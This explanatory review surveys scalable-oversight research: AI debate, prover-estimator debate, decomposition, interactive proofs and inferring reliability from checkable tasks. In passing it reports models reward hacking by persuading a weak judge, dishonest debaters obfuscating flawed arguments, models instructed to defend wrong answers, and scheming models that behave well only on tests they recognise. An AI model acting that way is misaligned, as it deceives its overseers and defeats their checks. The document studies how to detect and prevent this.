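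People usually combine reading an explanation with considering how it was produced. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and the suspect seems unlikely to be able to invent such a story. The same alibi from a superintelligent AI would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a manager can still rely on a code review that catches only innocent mistakes if there is good reason to think the programmer isn't hiding bugs.

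Carlsmith also sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as a model's error rate. In what he calls normal science, researchers must interpret results, but they can test their interpretations with new experiments or mathematics. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue. He thinks humanity has a fairly strong record of judging normal science but a weak one for conceptual research.

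Much safety research is experimental, so Carlsmith expects that people can check it about as well as they check biology or physics. If AI systems could do this work reliably, they could run huge numbers of experiments on ways of judging conceptual research. For example, they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of assistance help people find them.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that experimental work is so easy to separate from the rest. Even an automated search for bad behaviour involves choosing which behaviours to look for and deciding how to interpret what the model does. They also disagree with Carlsmith about the last step, in which people combine different kinds of evidence into a safety case for an AI researcher. Carlsmith accepts that this step is necessary and is cautiously optimistic that people can do it without major conceptual advances. Bowkis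 and colleagues think people could get it badly wrong without noticing, even if every experiment is sound.

A comment on the LessWrong copy of the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* similarly objects that developers can ultimately measure progress in AI capabilities by things like revenue, but can assess alignment only through human judgement, which may be faulty.

The calculation supports Bowkis and colleagues on one point, because many good experiments don't guarantee a good estimate. But it also shows that Carlsmith's plan could help most by testing the shared assumption itself, since one experiment that does this could help more than any number that rely on the assumption.

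### Debate before a judge

In debate, two models argue for different answers, or one defends an answer and the other criticises it, and a judge who may know less than either decides who is right. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate could settle a dispute about code that is too long for the judge to read. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value. The code's author traces what the function does, and the critic objects to one step that uses a shared library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library the system runs, and the judge can look that up.

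Debate seems to help people correct their judgments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked participants to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. They then watched two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate the statements, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, a single AI adviser argued for one statement and answered questions, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

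The debate group started below chance, so it had more room to improve, and its final accuracy was only about one standard error above that of the adviser group. But accuracy also rose, from 52.0% to 63.0%, in a third group that read debates before discussing them, though the discussion added nothing. Carro and colleagues got the best result, a rise from 45.8% to 65.3%, by combining participants' votes, weighted by confidence, but this was a new analysis of the same people's answers.

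AI judges benefit less consistently. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. In three pairs, debate raised the weaker model's combined score for judging right and wrong answers by 7 to 16 points. It made no clear difference in the other two. Nearly all the benefit came from the first critique. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. These conditions are plausible but not established, because the study tested only five pairs.

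Debate may be more useful in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, using a weaker judge model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to persuade the judge, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. When the same model also learned to act as a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and largely stayed there. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap.

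The steadier accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. But the researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words. In early experiments without a limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, since the judge favoured longer text.

People are also sensitive to style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates, the researchers gave one side a manipulative style, such as heavy jargon or extra length. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was right or wrong. The researchers used only manipulations that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so a style chosen at random would probably have a smaller effect.

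Debate can also favour answers that are easy to defend. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may recognise a pattern without being able to explain it. An experienced forecaster can have a similar problem. If the best forecast depends on many weak clues and a worse one on a single vivid comparison, a debater who wants to win may argue for the worse one. The paper also notes that most studies test only whether the judge reached the right verdict, not whether the judge found the real flaw.

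### Flaws that nobody can locate

A dishonest debater can break a claim into so many difficult parts that the opponent can't find the false one. Both debaters may know that the argument must be wrong somewhere, but the judge sees only that the opponent can't name the mistake. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it arose unplanned in debate experiments reported in 2020.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the critic with an estimator. The author, whom they call the prover, still divides the claim into parts, but the estimator only has to give the probability that each part is true. The prover then has to pick an estimate that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If the claim has a flaw that neither of them can locate, the estimator can give many parts a low probability, and wins because the prover can't show which of those estimates is unreasonable.

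"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computing power. An honest prover can win too, but only with an argument whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities the estimator assigns to its steps. If an argument needs 100 independent steps to hold, it is 90% likely to hold when each step is 99.9% likely, but only 37% likely when each is 99% likely. Few judges could tell 99.9% from 99%, so the method rejects such arguments even when they are correct.

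The result is theoretical, and the paper has no experiments with language models. Three of the researchers found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

### Splitting the question

Decomposition replaces a hard question with several easier ones. A model divides the question into parts and answers those it is confident about, a person answers the rest, and the model combines the answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions that GPT-5-mini was least confident about. People's accuracy rose by 10 points on factual questions that required searching, 25 points on questions about long texts and 18 points on very difficult exam questions. Each gain was measured on 30 questions or fewer, so the sizes are uncertain.

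Decomposition didn't help on three sets of questions about detecting deception. Xu and colleagues think the parts covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI was acting deceptively, so a reader could answer every part correctly and still miss the deception.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 3,957 safety-related questions. The majority vote of people working alone was correct on 62.5% of them, compared with 65.3% for a Claude Sonnet model. The people and the model often failed on different questions, so someone who could always tell which was right would have scored 78.0%. A model's mistakes also overlapped less with people's than with another model's.

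Decomposition raised people's accuracy to 64.5%, but it made them worse at correcting the AI. On questions the Gemini model got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. One reason may be that the model suggested answers. On one set of questions about different cultures, it had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers. The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, but it is a warning that people can catch fewer of an AI system's mistakes even as their overall accuracy rises.

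Bowkis and colleagues expect further problems with decomposing safety assessments. Some parts will still be matters of judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on a small model is to a large one. Decomposition still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but then someone has to combine probabilities that depend on one another. The ten papers in the calculation could each pass a separate check and still lead to an estimate of 0.25%.

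### Questioning the author

In an interactive proof, a weak checker questions a powerful author and accepts the claim only after enough answers pass. The checker asks for one piece of evidence at a time, rather than receiving it all at once as with a certificate. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a person could rely on this method, given that people make mistakes too.

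The questions must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the author replies. For example, to check a claimed product of two matrices (tables of numbers), the checker can multiply both sides of the equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. This takes much less work than multiplying the matrices again. A wrong product passes each check at most half the time, so it passes five independent checks at most 1/32 of the time (about 3%).

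The method is much less efficient when each question covers only a small part of the claim. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. If the schedule breaks only one requirement, a random check has a 1% chance of selecting it. An organiser who carries out 90% of checks correctly would need more than 300 random checks to reduce the chance of accepting the schedule to 5%. Going through the whole list twice would take 200 checks and miss the broken requirement only 1% of the time, if the organiser's mistakes are independent.

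The organiser has a complete list, but nobody can write down 100 requirements for a foreign policy and guarantee that every bad policy breaks at least one. A minister may still learn a lot by questioning an adviser, but the mathematical guarantee no longer applies.

So far, Zhang and colleagues have tested the idea only with AI models in both roles, using a looser form of questioning that lacks the guarantee. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers to 198 difficult science questions. Haiku accepted unchanged 66.9% of Sonnet's right answers and 14.9% of its wrong ones. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it 6.1% of the time. The rate was 9.1% when they also told Sonnet that its questioner was a smaller model and to keep up a convincing defence.

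### Reasoning from tasks that people can check

All of these experiments used questions with known answers, because otherwise nobody could have scored the results. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) tests an AI checker on mathematics problems by hiding the answer key from it and counting the flawed answers it accepts. The paper leaves tests on tasks without clear answers for later work.

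A checker that performs well on one kind of task is not guaranteed to perform equally well on another. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their simulation with 513 questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 25.0% of Sonnet's right answers and 32.1% of its wrong ones. Haiku's results on the first set would have badly misled anyone who relied on them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, questioning GPT-5.5, did better on the harder questions, accepting 73.5% of right answers and 36.9% of wrong ones.

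Carlsmith suggests measuring how performance changes with difficulty. Suppose people can check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that a model trained on levels 1 and 2 will also do well on level 3. The evidence is stronger if the same pattern holds across many levels and subjects, including some that the researchers set aside while developing the method.

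The training task can also differ from the target task in kind, as well as in difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues consider training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model could predict their results perfectly and still design bad tests. To infer that a model that predicts well also designs well, researchers would need either a theory that reliably predicts how training on one task affects performance on another, or an independent way to judge performance on the task they care about.

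Researchers could look for such a theory, or test a proposed one, on tasks that the checker can't easily judge but someone else can. For example, non-experts could use debate or decomposition to judge medical arguments that specialists can already assess. Researchers could also give a model the notes from a finished research project whose results came out after the model's training data ended, and see whether it reaches the conclusions that later held up. Carlsmith proposes a similar test for forecasting, using events that the model hasn't seen. These tests come closer to real conceptual work than mathematics problems do, but they can't cover arguments that no expert can judge.

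The inference also requires a model to behave the same way whether or not anyone can check its work. A scheming model could do well on every test it recognised and behave differently elsewhere, so Carlsmith treats detecting and preventing scheming as an essential part of judging the source. Adding more tests that the model recognises wouldn't solve this problem.

Finally, besides testing how well a model judges each piece of evidence, researchers would need to test how well it combines them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having models predict groups of related events whose outcomes the researchers already know. A model that treats ten reports based on the same mistaken assumption as ten independent pieces of evidence would make overconfident predictions, and the researchers could detect this by comparing the predictions with the known outcomes.
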